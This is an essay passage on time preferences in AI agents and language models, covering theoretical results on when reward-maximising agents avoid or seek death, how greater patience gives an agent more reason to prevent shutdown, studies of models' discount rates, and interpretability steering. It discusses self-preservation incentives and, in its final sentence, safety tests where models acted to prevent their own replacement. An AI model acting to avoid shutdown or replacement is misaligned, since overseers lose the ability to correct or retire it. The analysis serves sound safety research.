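The range of rewards designers choose can also determine whether an agent avoids death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied theoretical agents that maximize reward and have no feelings about dying. They show that death, for these agents, is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the agent can still get more than zero, it avoids certain death. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that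 the rewards for living are always below zero, the agent seeks death when it can.

Subtracting 1 from the reward for each activity does not normally change an agent's choices. An activity that gave 0.7 now gives −0.3, and one that gave 0.3 now gives −0.7, so the first is still better. But death still gives 0, so it goes from the worst of the three options to the best. Such an agent would continue or stop depending on how its rewards compare with zero, without any fear of death or wish for it.

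One of these agents, AIXI, is an idealization that no real computer could run. It starts without knowing how its environment works and learns from experience. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the lower it estimates its risk of dying, and that the estimate approaches zero whatever the true risk is. Nora, who did not know whether her life would end, reasoned similarly. But AIXI may still expect to die if it takes an action it has never tried, so its growing confidence does not necessarily make it reckless.

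An agent with a short horizon has little reason to prevent a distant shutdown. If *g* is 0.99 and the agent receives the same reward at every step, the rewards after step 1,000 make up about 0.004 percent of the total value of its future. It should avoid being switched off at the next step, but it should give up almost nothing now to prevent a shutdown 1,000 steps away. If *g* is 0.9995, a shutdown 1,000 steps away would remove about 61 percent of that value, so making an agent more patient can also give it more reason to protect itself.

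## What time preferences do language models show?

Language models usually look more patient than people when choosing between sums of money. Most leading models make fairly consistent choices that imply a discount rate of 4 to 8 percent a year, while smaller ones can look patient or extremely impatient depending on how a researcher asks. Even the consistent answers probably reflect what a model has learned about money more than a time preference of its own.

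A language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then train it further to answer questions helpfully. It has no body that ages, which makes it an interesting case for studying whether impatience depends on aging. But its choices are not a clean measure of how an agent untouched by death would choose, because the people who wrote its training text were aging and knew that they would die. A model that takes $100 today over $110 next year may be repeating those people's impatience, and a model that waits may be repeating their advice about saving.

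### Choosing for a user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions, and had the model explain its choice.

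The researchers then looked for the interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. No model's answers fitted one rate perfectly, so they also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 for a perfect fit and lower for worse fits.

The rates ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a median of about 5.7 percent. All but one model had a reliability of at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. Robson and Samuelson cite measured rates of 12 to 20 percent for people.

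However, an adviser with no time preference could give the same answers by comparing each offer with what the client's money could earn in the meantime. The prompt put the models in the adviser's position, and most of their rates are close to what a saver or investor might hope to earn.

The rates also depended on the delay, as these six models show:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
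|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

For 14 of the 16 models, the discount rate was higher at one month than at one year, which looks like present bias. Fish and colleagues note that Mazeika and co-authors suggested in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models may discount hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, the rate should keep falling as the delay grows, but for 12 of the 16 models it was higher at five years than at one year, sometimes only slightly.

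Fish and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may instead reflect the trouble of arranging a later payment. A model that discounted $100 at 5 percent a year but also required an extra $1 for any wait would have an implied annual rate of about 17 percent at one month, 6 percent at one year and barely more than 5 percent at five years. That could explain the high rates at one month, but not the rise between one year and five.

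In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, and the reasons it gave were unrelated to the risk of dying. It wrote that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money, and that $5 would not make up for having to keep track of the payment.

### The same model can look patient and impatient

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a 27-question delay-discounting questionnaire that psychologists use with people. They then estimated *k*, which measures how steeply each model discounts delayed rewards, assuming hyperbolic discounting. Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B had a *k* of 0.0025 per day, and the larger Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model all had 0.0016. The human control group in an earlier study had 0.013. At the human rate, a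 reward loses half its value if delayed by 77 days, and at 0.0016 it takes a delay of 625 days.

The researchers then asked the Qwen models the same questions with different amounts, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find the later sum at which each answer changed. For Qwen3-4B, the median *k* was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire result and higher than the human figure. When the researchers told it to reason in writing before answering, they could find such a sum for only 10 of the 27 questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and its written reason was that immediate money could meet immediate needs.

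Qwen3-4B's written reasoning did not always match its answers. While playing a heroin patient, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait for $280. It also gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 immediately whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but took the $47 only when the later sum was $924. We should therefore be cautious about treating any model's explanation, including Gemini's, as the cause of its choice.

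The format of the question can affect a model's answer as much as the amounts. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first question at which it would wait.

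Waiting three more weeks to get 20 cents instead of 19 yields a return of more than 140 percent a year. Any model with a discount rate below that should switch at the second question, so this test cannot distinguish a rate of 4 percent from one of 100 percent. It can detect only extreme impatience or confusion. Some models, such as grok-3, gave the same answer in every trial. GPT-4o's answers were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the model to a random number generator.

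Fish and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o and gave it a reliability score of 0.87. They asked one question at a time and let the model explain its answers, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a single number that summed up eight choices. GPT-4o may well choose consistently between two sums but be unable to work through all eight choices without writing anything down.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trade money against time consistently. They offered choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days, with delays of up to 180 days. A chooser should demand a larger premium for a longer delay. The models tested included small versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo, and most did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B even seemed to need less compensation for longer delays. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but the premiums it required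 changed when the researchers turned its reasoning on or off.

The offers may have made patient models' choices look erratic. A model that discounted at 5 percent a year would prefer $55 in 180 days to anything less than about $53.70 today. Nearly all the later sums in the experiment were more generous than that, so the model would accept almost every later offer, and its few refusals would show little about how delay affected it. But a patient model should also have waited consistently, and Tak and colleagues found that several models did not reliably become more willing to wait when the premium per day rose.

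Small models sometimes seem to misunderstand the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and most versions of the question gave a deadline for the results. With a two-year deadline, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time when the deadline was between one and five years away. With a two-year deadline, it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order of the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

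These deadlines are different from the "time horizon" in AI benchmarks, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, usually measured by how long they take a person. That time horizon doesn't measure how far into the future a model's preferences extend.

### Preference, prediction or instruction

When a model chooses between sums of money, it could be expressing a preference, predicting what a person would say, or giving the answer the user seems to want. Researchers can partly tell these apart by changing the prompt.

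Leading models reliably follow instructions about discounting. In another experiment, Fish and colleagues told models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular interest rate, from 1 to 20 percent. They used sums close to the point where the correct choice changes, because mistakes are easiest there. The 15 models they tested chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time. The discount rates of 4 to 8 percent that most models show are therefore defaults that a user can override.

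Vaguer instructions worked less well. When Mazyaki and colleagues told models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both trained to reason before they answer, shifted strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future.

On the 27-question test, models' *k* was only an eighth to a fifth of the human figure. This counts against the explanation that models predict how people answer, since they should then be about as impatient as people. But models learn from what people write, which differs from how people choose. Someone who spends her whole salary by the 20th of the month may still tell others to save. A model that learned from such advice would look patient and still be imitating people.

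Rios-Sialer and colleagues told models to answer as a heroin patient. On the standard questionnaire, the discount rate *k* rose by a factor of about 1.6, close to the roughly twofold difference between real patients and the control group. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned first, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 questions. Its stated reason was that delaying gratification might help with recovery. Real patients discount steeply, so the model seems to have drawn on writing about how patients ought to behave.

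Some models also appealed to what people usually do. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked for explanations, a Grok model wrote that waiting three weeks for one more cent would not seem worth it "to most people", but then decided that waiting was rational. A DeepSeek model kept choosing the earlier payment until it had fallen to 14 cents, and called this typical discounting behavior. Others, notably Gemini and Qwen models, often declined to choose or said they could not express preferences. These responses don't show that the models lack preferences, because developers may have trained them to answer this way.

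DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini made patient choices when told to act as an AI. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that these models regard themselves as future-oriented. But both models were also patient when told to act as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. People have long written about machines as calm and calculating, so "an AI" may be another character whose patience the models can predict.

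Tak and colleagues found that emotions can work in the same way. Qwen3-4B never chose to gamble when a prompt told it that it felt even mild fear. Frightened people also become more cautious, but much less uniformly. The model had no life or savings to protect, so its choices presumably reflected what it had learned about how fear affects people.

A preference should stay much the same when irrelevant details change. Fish and colleagues tested this by giving the user one of 36 names. The names made no significant difference, and differences between models explained 97.9 percent of the variation in rates. This is good evidence that leading models have stable defaults, though changing a name is a very mild change compared with changing the task.

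Following instructions does not rule out a preference either. An accountant can apply a client's interest rate even if she would love to spend her own money today. The bigger problem is that a model never receives the $100 and could not spend it. A better test would offer the model a choice between things its training has given it a reason to pursue, such as finishing a small task now or a more valuable one later. Even then, the result might not match the discount factor used in training.

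### Looking inside a model

Evidence from inside a model could help separate a real tendency from noise. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied the newer version of Qwen3-4B, which processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. They trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether the text concerned a short-term or a long-term option. Using the numbers from layer 26, it was right 99.2 percent of the time.

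This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. Components in layers 21, 24, 31 and 35 had the largest effects. Several other methods also pointed to layers 17 to 35.

The researchers also changed the model's choices directly. Adding a particular pattern of numbers at layer 22 multiplied the odds that the model favored a long-term option over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the reverse pattern made its writing focus on urgent problems. Adding either pattern more strongly made the text worse.

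The model's choices about time depend on identifiable activity inside it, but much of that activity may reflect how the model processes a deadline more than any preference. When the prompt stated no deadline, copying activity between runs had weaker effects, and fewer components were involved. The same layers also contained information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so they are not specific to time preference.

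These experiments also can't show whose patience the model represents. The model needs some internal representation of thrift to predict how a thrifty grandmother would choose, and changing that representation would change its answers just as changing its own preference would. Researchers could look for internal activity that affects the model's choices when it has no role to play but doesn't affect its predictions about other people. Finding some would be much better evidence of a preference. If every change affected both equally, the model's own choices might be just another prediction.

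### What would count as an end?

Before asking whether a language model discounts for its own death, we have to decide what would count as its death. One candidate is the end of a conversation, because a model usually carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developer has given it a memory. But identical copies of the model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and closing one doesn't affect the others, so it is hard to call the end of a conversation a death.

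The choices in these studies don't suggest that models treat the end of a conversation as death. Every later payment would arrive after the conversation was over. A model that wanted the money for itself and expected to cease to exist when the conversation ended should therefore take any immediate sum over any later one. Qwen3-4B came closest when it chose $31 immediately over $620 later, but it cited a person's need for cash.

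Losing a memory is more like the weakening connections between earlier and later selves that Derek Parfit described. Suppose an assistant has kept notes on a project with the same user for a year. If someone deletes the notes, the assistant keeps the abilities it had on its first day but no longer has a record of what it was working on or why. An assistant that cared about the project might have reason to finish before the deletion, much as a person might settle her affairs before her memory failed.

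Retirement, when a developer stops offering a model, looks most like death from the outside, and it can come quickly. Fish and colleagues collected most of their data on Gemini 1.5 Pro by March 2025, but Google had deprecated the model by January 2026, when the researchers ran the test with stated interest rates. All their models dated from May 2024 or later, so this one lasted less than two years, compared with about 40 years for a human career.

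If language models discounted for their own retirement, they should be far less patient than they are. A language model with a constant risk of retirement and an average of two years in service has a hazard of 0.5 a year. If it cared only about what happened before its retirement, that hazard would add 50 percentage points to its discount rate in Yaari's model. The highest rate that Fish and colleagues found at a delay of five years was 12.6 percent. The models were choosing for users, who would outlast them, and a model's training text contains little about its own retirement because most of that text predates the model's release.

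Retirement also need not be final. A developer can keep a copy of a retired model and run it again years later, unchanged. Anyone can download a model like Qwen3-4B, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments on a laptop. If Alibaba stopped supporting Qwen3-4B, its users could keep running it for as long as they had working computers.

In some safety tests, models have acted to prevent their own replacement after reading that it was about to happen. But researchers designed many of these scenarios to provoke such behavior, and it is often unclear whether the models were trying to survive, finish a task or play a role.
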